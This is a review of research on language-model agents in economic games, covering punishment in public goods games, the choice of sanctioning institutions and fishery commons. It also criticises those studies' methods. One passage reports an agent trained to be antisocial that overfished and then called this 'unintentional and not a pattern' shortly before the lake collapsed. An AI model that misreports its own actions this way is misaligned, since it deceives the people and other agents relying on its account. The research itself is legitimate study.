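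Revenge probably explains part of the antisocial punishment. People who had been punished in one round gave out more of it in the next, and this effect was clearly significant in seven of the cities. They could not see who had punished them, but they had most reason to suspect high contributors. Revenge cannot explain all of it, and Herrmann and colleagues suggest several other motives, including competition. Each point spent on punishment takes 3 points from the target, so the punisher gains 2 points on the target whatever the target has contributed. Somebody who wants to finish first therefore has a reason to punish anyone.

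In 11 cities, low contributors who were punished gave significantly more in the next round, but the increase was smaller where antisocial punishment was common. Someone who expects to be punished for contributing as well as for free riding has little reason to contribute more. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against cheating on taxes or fares, though these are correlations across 16 groups of students.

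### What a study has to record

The human results show that average contributions with and without the punishment option are not enough to describe how players use it. A study of language models should record at least the following.

- How often players punish, counted over decisions. Four players with three possible targets each have 120 chances to punish in ten rounds. If a model took a random 3% of these chances, about 97% of its runs would still contain at least one punishment.
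- How much they spend per round, together with the maximum. At up to 10 points per target, the maximum is 30 points per player.
- Whom they target, measured by the gap between the target's contribution and the punisher's. Researchers also need to know what random punishment would look like. In a group with one free rider, two of a contributor's three possible targets have given as much as the contributor, so random punishment is 67% antisocial.
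- Whether players contribute more after receiving punishment. The right comparison is with players who gave equally little and escaped it, because low contributors may give more in the next round anyway.
- Whether players who receive punishment give out more of it in the next round. Language models can retaliate only if the prompt tells them that they were punished.
- What the group earns after subtracting the costs on both sides. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) points out that higher contributions need not make a group better off, and that after 25 years of research the conditions under which punishment does so remain unclear. By the formula above, a point of punishment has to bring in almost 7 extra points of contributions before the group gains from it.

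The goal stated in the prompt affects what all these measures mean. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), the prompt for a ten-round game with punishment gives each player the sole objective of maximising its own score. For such a player, punishing in round ten is a mistake, and punishing earlier makes sense only as a way to raise later contributions. Its spending on punishment is therefore not evidence of a willingness to sacrifice points for a norm.

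Two models can spend the same amount on punishment and have opposite effects on the group. Suppose the four members contribute 20, 20, 10 and 0 points. Each receives 20 points from the pool, so they earn 20, 20, 30 and 40. The first member is a language model that spends 4 points on punishment.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Points spent | 4 | 4 |
| Target | The member who gave 0 | The other member who gave 20 |
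| Target's earnings after punishment | 28 | 8 |
| What the target would have earned with the opposite contribution | 28 (by giving 20) | 32 (by giving 0) |
| Group earnings after costs | 94 | 94 |
| Share of punishment that is antisocial | 0% | 100% |

Model A's punishment exactly cancels the gain from free riding. Model B's punishment makes full contribution the worst choice its target could have made, and a target that learns from this will give less. Both models punish equally often, spend the same amount and leave the group with the same earnings in that round. They can be distinguished only by data on whom they punish or by contributions in later rounds.

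### Small models with the option to punish

Bin Tareaf added a punishment stage to his ten-round public goods game, using the same payoffs, 1-for-3 punishment rate and limit of 10 points per target as Herrmann and colleagues. Each group again consisted of four copies of one model. The median model punished in 97% of its runs, and median spending was 2.5 points per player per round.

At that rate, a group of four loses 40 points a round, including the 10 it spends on punishment, unless the program stops earnings from falling below zero. Full cooperation creates only 48 points more than no cooperation, so the group would have to raise its total contributions by almost 67 of the possible 80 points to break even.

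Contributions did not rise to make up for this. Among the nine models whose final-round contributions could be compared with and without the punishment option, four contributed less with it, by as much as 0.53 of the endowment, or more than 10 of the 20 points. The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest falls, and across eleven models the rank correlation between spending and the change in contributions was −0.84. Two models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, never punished in any run, and their contributions did not change.

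Bin Tareaf concludes that the models understand the option to punish and use it, but that groups respond to punishment in the opposite way to people. The correlation does not establish this, because low contributions may have provoked the punishment instead of resulting from it. The longer prompt could also have lowered contributions by itself, for example by making the game look hostile or by suggesting that players save points for punishing. If so, contributions would be lower in round one, before anyone has been punished. And if the models punished generous members, then contributing less was a reasonable response, which some of the human groups also showed. A program could isolate the effect of being punished by assigning punishment at random among players who had contributed the same amount.

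The eleven models are also not fully independent evidence, since seven of them belong to the Qwen family. The reported p-value of 0.001 was calculated as if they were.

The two models that never punished, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, also provide little evidence of restraint. Without the punishment stage, every copy of Qwen3-8B contributed everything and every copy of Qwen3-14B contributed half, in both the first and last rounds. If they contributed the same way when punishment was available, there were no free riders to punish. Any punishment among players who all give the same amount counts as antisocial by the definition above, so self-play can prevent researchers from observing the punishment of free riders.

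Two further problems complicate the comparison with human results. Eight of the eleven models already contributed at least 78% of the endowment in the final round without punishment, which left less room for a rise than in human groups, where most people had stopped contributing by then. Bin Tareaf also takes his benchmark for the effect of punishment from an experiment that Fehr and Gächter published in 2000, in which punishment deducted a percentage of earnings at a rising price, whereas his models paid 1 unit to deduct 3. Herrmann and colleagues' public dataset, *Data from: Antisocial punishment across societies*, would be a closer match.

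The article reports how often the models punished and how much they spent, but gives no figures on whom they punished, so it is unclear whether the heavy spenders resembled Model A or Model B. Other researchers could use his public transcripts to find out. Like his ultimatum results, these results are not evidence about frontier models.

### Whom the Qwen 2.5 models punished

Teo measured targeting in the same family of models he used to study contributions over rounds. His punishment condition copies the rules of Herrmann and colleagues. The targeting slope in the table is how much more punishment a player received for each extra point it had contributed, so a positive slope means more generous players were punished more. The last column gives the correlation between the punishment a player received in one round and the punishment it gave out in the next.

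| Model size | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round 1 | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
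| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

Contributions were lower with punishment at every model size, by 0.25 to 2.32 points. Three of the six models punished generous players more. Only the largest model punished mainly low contributors, and it gained nothing from doing so.

Teo argues that the antisocial punishment is a reflex against whoever stands out, because the models did not retaliate and the pattern was already there in round one. This holds for the 1.5B and 14B models. The 7B model, however, punished low contributors in round one but generous ones over the game as a whole, so its targeting changed after round one.

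The evidence against retaliation is weaker than it looks, because the printed prompt for the punishment decision shows only the current contributions and the price of punishing, not what happened in earlier rounds. If the models saw nothing else, they could not have taken revenge, because they had no record of being punished. The prompt also doesn't explain what the pot is for. Without the rules, a model has no basis for treating a 14-point contribution as a benefit to the others, which might account for some of the odd targeting. None of the other prompts that Teo prints lists punishment received, either. A player could detect it only through lower earnings, and a model that has not detected it is unlikely to contribute more as a result.

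The parser also recorded unreadable replies as zero punishment, and Teo acknowledges that the true amounts may be higher. He expects little effect on the slopes and correlations, but zeros that occur at random pull a slope towards zero. If half of all replies were unreadable, a true slope of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. The values near zero for the 0.5B and 3B models could therefore mean that these models punished indiscriminately, or that the parser missed much of their punishment.

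Teo also varied the name of the sanction while keeping its cost and effect the same. The results above use "deduction", which he compared with "fee", "points" and "punishment" at four model sizes. Harsher words did not consistently lower contributions, and he concludes that the sanction's cost, not its connotations, causes the decline. But at three of the four sizes, the choice of word changed final contributions more than adding the punishment stage did, though in no consistent direction. The 14B model ended at 10.7 points under "punishment" and 5.9 under "points", a gap more than twice the effect of adding the punishment stage. With "fee", the 7B model ended at 16.0, slightly above its contribution without any sanction.

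Teo treats the antisocial targeting as a secondary observation that needs replication, because the slopes changed with both model size and wording. His results do show that models from one family, playing under the same rules, can differ in whom they punish, which average spending alone would not show. But his slope relates punishment only to the target's contribution, and the definition of antisocial punishment also depends on the punisher's contribution, so a direct comparison with the 16 cities would need both.

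### Agents instructed to punish

In a different kind of study, researchers assign each agent a way of punishing and observe which one spreads. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) had eight Llama 3 70B agents play a diner's dilemma in two groups of four. Each group splits a restaurant bill equally, and each diner orders either a budget or a premium meal. The premium meal is nicer, and the others pay most of the extra cost, so ordering it is the uncooperative choice. Every prompt included one of four strategies from a mathematical model by Boyd and Richerson (1992).

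- Easy-going cooperators order the budget meal and never punish.
- Cooperator-punishers order the budget meal and punish anyone who doesn't.
- Moralists do the same, and also punish those who fail to punish.
- Reluctant cooperators order the premium meal until someone punishes them, and the budget meal from then on.

The easy-going cooperators are second-order free riders, because they cooperate but leave the punishing to others. Boyd and Richerson's moralists remove the advantage of doing so by punishing non-punishers.

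After each meal, an agent *A* compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent *B* and adopted *B*'s strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(payoff of *B* − payoff of *A*)).

*A* switches 88% of the time if *B* has earned 2 points more, and still switches half the time if they have earned the same. The researchers ran six simulations of ten meals each, one for each combination of two starting populations and three prices of punishment.

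| Loss to target : cost to punisher | Start: 3 moralists, 2 punishers, 2 reluctant, 1 easy-going | Start: 2 moralists, 2 punishers, 3 reluctant, 1 easy-going |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | Reluctant cooperators take over | Reluctant cooperators take over |
| 3 : 1 | Moralists and punishers remain | Only moralists remain |
| 6 : 1 | Only moralists remain | Moralists and punishers remain |

The reluctant cooperators disappeared when the prompt stated the costs. Without stated costs, the language model had to supply its own values, and Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suggest that it made punishment too mild. The results at 3:1 and 6:1 differ in no clear pattern, and the difference may be chance. Once nobody orders the premium meal, moralists and punishers earn the same, and agents keep switching between the two strategies at random. The researchers ran only one simulation for each combination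 of settings, so they cannot say how often each outcome would occur, and they call their results preliminary.

The agents followed their strategies almost perfectly, choosing the right meal every time. The simulation therefore reproduces Boyd and Richerson's model faithfully, but it gives little evidence about the dispositions of Llama 3. Moralists punish because they are instructed to, much as a model told to maximise its points defects because of that instruction. Reluctant cooperators also follow their prompt when they start ordering the budget meal after a scolding, whereas the experiments with people had to discover how participants responded to punishment, and found that the response varied from city to city. Because a formula decides who imitates whom, the spread of moralists does not show that a language model would choose to become one.

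To find out whether a model chooses to punish, a researcher has to describe the option without prescribing a strategy and let the model decline. Researchers can also let agents choose whether to have peer punishment at all, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did by letting players pick a group with or without sanctions. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated about the rules of their own society in 30 runs across three environments, one of which was a public goods game where a player could spend 1 token to remove 3 from another. The agents proposed many penalties, but always for the simulation or an overseer to impose, and no run produced a rule under which agents would pay to punish one another. They might still punish if asked during a game, as most of Bin Tareaf's models did in nearly every run.

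## Choosing and building institutions that enforce norms

With peer punishment, each player decides case by case whether to act against a free rider. Groups outside the laboratory often also agree on standing rules, such as a catch limit with a fine for exceeding it. To find out whether language models do the same, experiments test four abilities: enforcing a norm by directly imposing a sanction, choosing an institution that the experimenter designed, inventing a new rule, and obeying a rule already in force. A model can have one of these abilities and lack the others. For example, the agents that Warnakulasuriya and colleagues instructed to punish obeyed their prompts and enforced a norm, but they neither chose nor invented it.

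### How people came to prefer sanctions

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, let people choose the rules they played under. Eighty-four participants played in seven groups of twelve for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every participant chose between a sanctioning institution, whose members could reward and punish one another, and one without sanctions. Each then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into their institution's pool. The experimenters multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among that institution's members.

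In a second stage, everyone received another 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning institution could spend theirs on one another, and each token either added 1 to another member's earnings or took away 3. From the second round on, participants saw the average contributions and earnings in both institutions before they chose between them again.

Gürerk (2007), in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, reports that most participants avoided the sanctioning institution at first. Members who wanted to cooperate contributed a lot and punished free riders harshly. This lowered earnings in the short run, but the institution later became more profitable and attracted most of the others. According to Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 92.9% of the original participants chose it in the final round. Its members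 contributed 19.3 tokens on average and earned 51.4, while those who stayed outside contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to total earnings, so members would have earned 51.6 without any punishment. They therefore hardly punished by the end, and the threat of punishment was enough to keep contributions high.

Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European cities. They counted it as replicated in a city if, in the final round, at least 75% of participants and a majority in most groups chose the sanctioning institution, and its members both contributed and earned significantly more than the others. Five cities met every criterion. Members did not earn significantly more in Oxford or Warsaw, and only 63.9% of Oxford participants chose the sanctioning institution. Punishment in the final round, when it could no longer change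 anyone's behaviour, seems to explain the earnings result. By the same calculation, members in these two cities earned 5 to 6 tokens less than their contributions would have produced without punishment, compared with less than 2 in the other five.

Gürerk also tested reward and punishment separately. Groups that could only punish did as well as those with both options. In groups that could only reward, cooperation started fairly high but fell to a low level, possibly because cooperators mostly rewarded people who were already cooperating. In another experiment, participants who had read about the results of earlier games were less reluctant to join the punishing group and reached full cooperation sooner. A language model that has read published accounts of these experiments may resemble those informed participants more than the original ones.

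### The same choice with language models

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of one model play a 15-round game that kept the original endowments, multiplier and effects of reward and punishment tokens. Each player earns 52 tokens a round if everybody contributes everything and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes.

The table shows averages over all rounds, except for the two human percentages marked "final", which come from the end of the game. The punishment ratio is punishments divided by rewards.

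| Players | Contribution (of 20) | Earnings per round | Chose sanctions | Punishment ratio | Gave 15 or more | Gave 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | – | 92.9% (final) | 1.66 | 86.1% (final) | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 92.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 83.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 76.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 53.0% | 0% |
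| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 37.0 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 65.7% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 100% | 0.71 | 10.7% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 0% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 43.5 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 24.0% | 69.3% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four patterns over time.

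- Increasingly cooperative: Llama, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reached high contributions and kept them up.
- Increasingly defecting: o1-mini left the sanctioning institution, and its contributions collapsed.
- No change: o3-mini at low and medium effort kept giving about the same amount, often half of the endowment.
- Unstable: o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperating and defecting.

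The two models in the unstable group are the only ones that played just once, so it is unclear whether they are erratic in general or each had one erratic game.

The cooperative models and people came to choose the sanctioning institution in different ways. Most human participants discovered the benefits of sanctions by trying the alternative. Llama's players did not need to, and they rejected sanctions in only two of 525 choices over five runs. Comparing Llama's 99.6% with people's 92.9% misses this difference, so it would be fairer to compare the first-round choices of models and people.

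#### Reward and punishment

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, with punishment-to-reward ratios between 0.00 and 0.88, whereas people punished more than they rewarded. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues interpret this as a different mechanism of norm enforcement and question whether the models understand deterrence. But the four cooperative models never contributed 5 tokens or less, so their players never met a serious free rider. Many of o1-mini's free riders may have been in the institution without sanctions, where nobody could punish them. A better measure would be how much a model spends to punish a member of the sanctioning institution who has contributed nothing.

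The ratio also doesn't measure how much players punished or rewarded each other. Rewards move tokens from one player to another without changing the group's total, while each punishment token reduces that total by 4. Llama's players earned 4.4 tokens a round less than their contributions alone would have produced, which corresponds to about one punishment token per player per round. Llama's ratio is still only 0.06 because its players gave out so many rewards. The loss from punishment also explains why GPT-4o's players earned more than Llama's while contributing less.

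Cooperation is harder to sustain with rewards than with punishment. In a group of seven where the other six contribute everything, a player gains 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing. The others can cancel this gain by spending just over 5 tokens on punishment, and they need to do so only when somebody free-rides. With rewards alone, each contributor would have to receive over 15 tokens in every round, and free riders none. If all seven members give and receive equal rewards, nobody loses tokens, but a member who stops giving rewards keeps those tokens and still receives rewards from the others.

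It is also unclear whether sanctions of either kind kept the models' contributions up, because every game offered the sanctioning institution and there is no baseline without it. In one extra run per condition, Llama contributed 18.8 tokens when a punishment token removed 1 token instead of 3, and 18.5 when punishing cost three times as much. Llama gave almost everything whether punishment was weak, strong or expensive, so it may be disposed to give regardless of punishment.

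#### The o1 models and the others

The standard models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens, and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. The paper's title describes reasoning models as free riders, which fits o1-mini and o1-preview but not o3-mini at medium effort, whose players chose sanctions in every round and always gave more than 5 tokens.

Comparing o3-mini at different levels of reasoning effort is more informative about deliberation, because only the effort changes. Average contributions rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, although the last figure comes from a single run in which 30% of decisions were free riding. This is weak evidence against the idea that more reasoning reduces cooperation.

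Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' written reasons for their choices into 15 categories. When choosing an institution, the cooperative models and o1-mini both cited maximising their payoff in about 94% of cases. When deciding how much to contribute, the cooperative models cited the benefits of cooperation in 92% of cases and o1-mini in 28%. Both groups' reasons thus gave high earnings as a goal but differed on how to reach it. However, GPT-4o was one of the cooperative models, so it was sorting some of its own reasons, and a stated reason may not be the cause of a choice.

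Most models in the table played five runs. Players in the same run respond to one another, so each of these models has five independent observations, not 525. All of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

### A player alone in an institution

When players split between two institutions, their incentive to free-ride depends on how many others have joined the same one, because a contributed token returns 1.6/*n* to its giver in an institution with *n* members. The last column assumes that all other members contribute everything.

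| Members | Return to the giver per token | Gain from keeping all 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | −12.0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 9.3 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 15.4 |
| 12 | 0.13 | 17.3 |

A player who is alone in an institution profits from contributing, because the whole multiplied pool comes back to them. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach prevented this in their experiment by having a lone member make no decisions and earn 40 tokens, as Lo Iacono and colleagues explain. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' published payoff formula has no such exception.

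If the program follows the formula, universal free riding is no longer an equilibrium of the whole game. Suppose all seven players are in the institution without sanctions and contribute nothing, so each earns 40. A player who moves to the empty sanctioning institution and contributes everything earns 52. This is a private investment, since there is no one else there to cooperate with, but the player would count as a high contributor who chose sanctions. If a second player then joins and contributes nothing, the second player earns 56 and the first player's earnings fall to 36.

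This matters most for models that split between the institutions. In o1-mini's games, 28% of agents were in the sanctioning institution, or about two members on average, and in a group of two, a member gains only 4 tokens by free riding. A high contribution there is weaker evidence of cooperation than the same contribution in Llama's groups, which nearly always had seven members. Reporting contributions separately for each group size would remove the problem.

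### A shared resource that can collapse

Players in a public goods game decide how much to give, while players in a common-pool resource game decide how much to take from a stock that regrows, such as fish in a lake. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known common-pool resource game for language models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recount that smaller models usually emptied the lake in early GovSim experiments. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, but most later work on rules for shared resources starts from GovSim.

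Five agents fish in a lake for up to twelve months. The lake holds 100 tons of fish. Each month, each agent privately chooses how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish population collapses. *Theory of Scene* (2026) notes that the original also includes a conversation between the agents after each harvest and an optional hint about what would happen if everybody took the same amount.

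If each of the five agents takes 10 tons a month, 50 remain and double back to 100, so each can catch 120 tons in a year. A single month of overfishing by one agent can empty the lake. Suppose one agent takes 30 tons in the first month and the others take 10 each. The remaining 30 tons double to 60. If all five then take 10, only 10 tons remain, which double to 20, and in the third month the agents request 50 tons. To restore the lake to 100 tons, all five would have had to take only 2 tons each in the second month.

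*Social Priors* (2026) replaced one agent in a stable group of five with a model trained to behave antisocially. In one run, it took 30 tons of fish while the others took 10 each, then agreed to a limit of 10 when challenged. An antisocial agent described its overfishing as "unintentional and not a pattern" a month before the lake's fish stock collapsed. One such agent was enough to break cooperation, so talking about a limit did not enforce it.

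Survival of the lake is the most common measure in these games, but it doesn't show how the agents shared the fish. *Kant-Q* (2026) trained simple learning programs, not language models, on the GovSim fishery. With one set of agents, the lake lasted all twelve months and the average catch was 113 tons, close to the maximum of 120, but the agents divided the catch unequally and overfished in 16% of their monthly decisions. Studies of norm enforcement need to measure inequality and overfishing too, because agents can break a norm repeatedly without destroying the lake.

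Scores from different papers that use GovSim may not be comparable, because the setups differ. *Theory of Scene* removes the conversation and the hint. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) has 4 to 20 agents, a stock of 3,000 and 15 rounds. One greedy agent does far less damage in its first month in a lake that large than in a smaller one.

### Voting on a norm without knowing the payoffs

If a model is told that the remaining fish double, it can calculate a safe catch or recall one from similar problems in its training data. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, a paper for the AAMAS conference in May 2026, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues wanted to prevent this, so they did not tell their agents how effort turns into fish or how the stock regrows. Each agent knew that it was a villager who had to eat a fixed number of fish a day and would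 die if its payoff became negative. It learned the rest from its own results and from what other villagers did and earned.

In each round, every agent chose a fishing effort between 0 and 1 and could pick one villager to punish. It then revised its personal strategy and proposed a policy for the community in a sentence or two. All agents then voted, and the winning policy appeared word for word in the next round's prompts.

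The program calculates the next stock from *S*, the number of fish left after the harvest:

next stock = *S* + *r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/300).

The fish stock regrows fastest when it holds 150 fish. At that size, it can supply 15 fish a round in a harsh environment (*r* = 0.2), or 1.5 for each of ten villagers, and 45 a round in a rich one (*r* = 0.6). Gupta and colleagues tested seven models in both environments with altruistic, selfish or mixed starting strategies, and ran each combination ten times for up to 50 rounds. A run ended early if the stock collapsed or a villager starved.

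In the harsh environment, the choice of model explained only 6% of the variation in survival, and only Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o differed significantly from each other. In the rich environment, it explained 28%. There, DeepSeek-R1 survived significantly longer than every other model, often close to the 50-round limit, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30 rounds. Smaller models often survived longer when they started selfish, because altruistic villagers sometimes caught too little and starved. Survival in this game therefore depends on catching neither too much nor too little.

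DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers, which gave it an advantage over GPT-4o apart from any disposition to cooperate. The prompts asked for only a number or name, with no explanation, so GPT-4o had to answer immediately. Part of the gap between the two models may therefore come from R1 being able to reason about an unfamiliar lake before answering.

Gupta and colleagues tested what sustained the lake by removing the vote, social learning or both in games with three of the models. In social learning, agents see how well others are doing and can imitate them.

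| Version | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Social learning only | 17.6 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |

The last figure is inferred. The paper tests versions against an average of 20.98 rounds, and the degrees of freedom are consistent with this being the pooled average of all four versions, which would put the complete version at about 23. On these numbers, voting on a shared rule helped, but adding social learning did not. The benefit also depended on the model. With the vote alone, GPT-4o survived an average of 16.7 rounds, while the other two models averaged 32.3.

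These results provide little evidence about punishment, although it is part of the design. Gupta and colleagues turned punishment off only in simulations with simple rule-following programs, where the stock then declined faster. They report no such test with language models. It is also unclear how much punishing cost the punisher. The prompt leaves the amount blank and the method section requires it to be positive, but the appendix lists it as zero, against a penalty of 10 for the target. If the cost was zero for the language models, their punishment cannot show a willingness to pay to enforce a norm.

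In the examples that Gupta and colleagues print, agents revised their proposed rules over time. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o both began by recommending maximum effort. R1's policy had dropped to an effort of 0.6 by round 10, whereas GPT-4o's fell to 0.9, then 0.8, and reached 0.6 only in round 30. By round 40, R1's agents had voted for a rule requiring each villager to contribute part of their earnings to a common fund. The agents couldn't follow this rule because none of the game's four steps lets a villager transfer fish.

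### Returning the catch

*Restitution Over Deterrence*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examines how a group can deal with an adversarial outsider. In a standard fishing game, one such agent emptied the lake within two or three rounds, and social pressure from the others generally failed to prevent this. The researchers then let the agents sanction a member by majority vote, after which the program immediately returned that member's catch to the lake. Outcomes improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families (eight random seeds, p < 0.015). Expelling the outsider or returning the catch after a delay worked less well.

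The following example uses GovSim's arithmetic to suggest why the timing matters. The outsider takes 30 tons every month, and the other four take 10 each and never adjust.

| Response to the outsider | Fish at start of month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 0 | Empty in month 2 |
| Expulsion after month 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | Empty in month 3 |
| Return of the catch after the fish have bred | 100 | 90 | 70 | Empty in month 3 |
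| Immediate return | 100 | 100 | 100 | Lake survives |

Expulsion stops further overfishing but does not restore the lake, so the remaining four agents must fish less for it to recover. Fish returned late miss a month of doubling. Returning them immediately restores the lake even if the outsider never changes its behaviour, which fits the paper's explanation that formal enforcement works because it does not depend on social responsiveness. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone, so the need for a formal sanction may vary between models.

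Eight runs are enough to detect an effect this large. By chance alone, every run with the vote would beat its counterpart without it less than 1% of the time. But the size of the effect remains uncertain, and a ratio can make an outcome sound better than it is. For example, a lake that lasts 2.7 times as long as one that collapses after two months still collapses in the sixth month.

The mechanism also removes the second-order free-rider problem, because the program takes the fish from the offender and no agent has to spend its own earnings on punishment. The voters gain from a fuller lake. Since a vote against the outsider is in every other agent's interest, it is little evidence of willingness to make a sacrifice for a norm. The case is also an easy one for the majority because one agent is plainly at fault. A harder test would have three overfishers and two restrained agents, because the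 overfishers could then use their majority to take the catch of those who kept to the limit.

### Comparing what the designs measure

| Design | Enforcing | Choosing | Inventing | Obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Players pay to reward or punish | Each player picks one of two institutions | Not possible | No rule sets a required contribution |
| Gupta and colleagues | Players can punish, perhaps for free | Majority vote on a policy | Players write the policies | Visible only by comparing effort with the policy |
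| *Restitution Over Deterrence* | Players vote, and the program carries out the sanction | The researchers supply the mechanism | Not part of the mechanism | The sanction works without it |

A fourth design focuses on how agents invent rules and vote on them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), the members of a fishing commons vote on laws written as short programs. On one ballot, the lake can supply 28 fish a round and each agent needs 7, which is enough to keep only four of the five agents alive. The proposed law removes a member called Alex. Each voter is asked to vote and to say separately whether it sees a moral cost. This design avoids unworkable rules like the common fund that R1's agents adopted, because a law has to run as code before anybody votes on it. But because laws that pass take effect automatically, the experiment doesn't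 measure whether agents would obey them or pay to enforce them. The penalties that agents proposed in *Internal vs. External* have the same limitation.

Experiments with people show that a group's success under a rule is poor evidence that the group would adopt it. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) sorted participants into cooperative and uncooperative groups by how they had played a public goods game. Both types of group generally complied when the experimenters imposed a rule that demanded high contributions and set heavy punishments. But the uncooperative groups failed to reach high cooperation when they could vote on the rules.

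Language models may show the same gap between obeying a rule and choosing one. A researcher could test this by running one model in the same fishery with the same 10-ton limit, varying whether the program imposes the limit, the agents vote on it, or the agents have to propose it themselves. A further condition could charge each agent for sanctioning a violation. Comparing these conditions would show at which step a group of models fails. The existing studies can't show this because they also differ in the game, the models and the cost of enforcement.

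## Choosing opponents: copies, fixed strategies and mixed populations

A model that responds to its opponent has no single cooperation rate, because the rate depends on whom it meets. Let *p* be its reciprocation (how often it cooperates after cooperation) and *q* its forgiveness (how often it cooperates after a defection). If the opponent cooperates with probability *x*, independently of what the model does, the earlier formula for the rate from round two onwards becomes

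expected cooperation rate = *q* + (*p* − *q*)*x*.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Affonso reports *p* = 0.928 and *q* = 0.045. The formula gives a cooperation rate of 4.5% against an opponent who never cooperates, about 49% against one who cooperates half the time, and 92.8% against one who always cooperates. GPT-5 Nano's rate stays between 1% and 2.1% whatever the opponent does.

The table applies the formula to eight of Affonso's models. The third column shows how often their opponents had just cooperated, calculated from the decision counts he reports. All figures are percentages.

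| Model | Reported rate | Opponent had just cooperated | Expected rate, *x* = 0 | Expected rate, *x* = 0.5 | Expected rate, *x* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 72 | 4.5 | 48.7 | 92.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 62 | 0.3 | 42.0 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 68 | 1.5 | 36.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | 56 | 18.3 | 42.8 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 | 66 | 4.8 | 34.8 | 64.8 |
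| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 50 | 5.1 | 36.8 | 68.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5 | 47 | 24.1 | 36.2 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 31 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Of the eight models, Ministral cooperates the most against a constant defector and the second least against a constant cooperator. Opus cooperates more than Ministral once the opponent cooperates more than about 31% of the time.

### Which of Affonso's rankings hold

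Affonso's nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, which had just cooperated in 52% to 73% of decisions. For the sixteen models that also played one another, opponents had just cooperated in 27% to 62% of decisions. Rankings that mix the two groups are therefore doubtful.

GPT-5.4's reported cooperation rate, for example, is almost nine points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5's, but Haiku has slightly higher values of both *p* and *q*, so the formula gives Haiku the higher rate against every opponent. The differences in *p* and *q* are small enough to be chance, but apart from the first round, which the formula leaves out, there is no evidence in the data that GPT-5.4 is more cooperative. GPT-4.1 also ranks above GPT-4o Mini in the reported rates but below it when both face an opponent who cooperates half the time.

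The low ranking of GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash is much more robust. Even against a constant cooperator, their expected rates are 2.1%, 10.5% and 12.5%. Affonso's headline figure, a 48-fold difference between Opus and GPT-5 Nano, varies more with the opponent. The formula gives a ratio of 4.5 against a constant defector, 31 at *x* = 0.5 and 44 against a constant cooperator.

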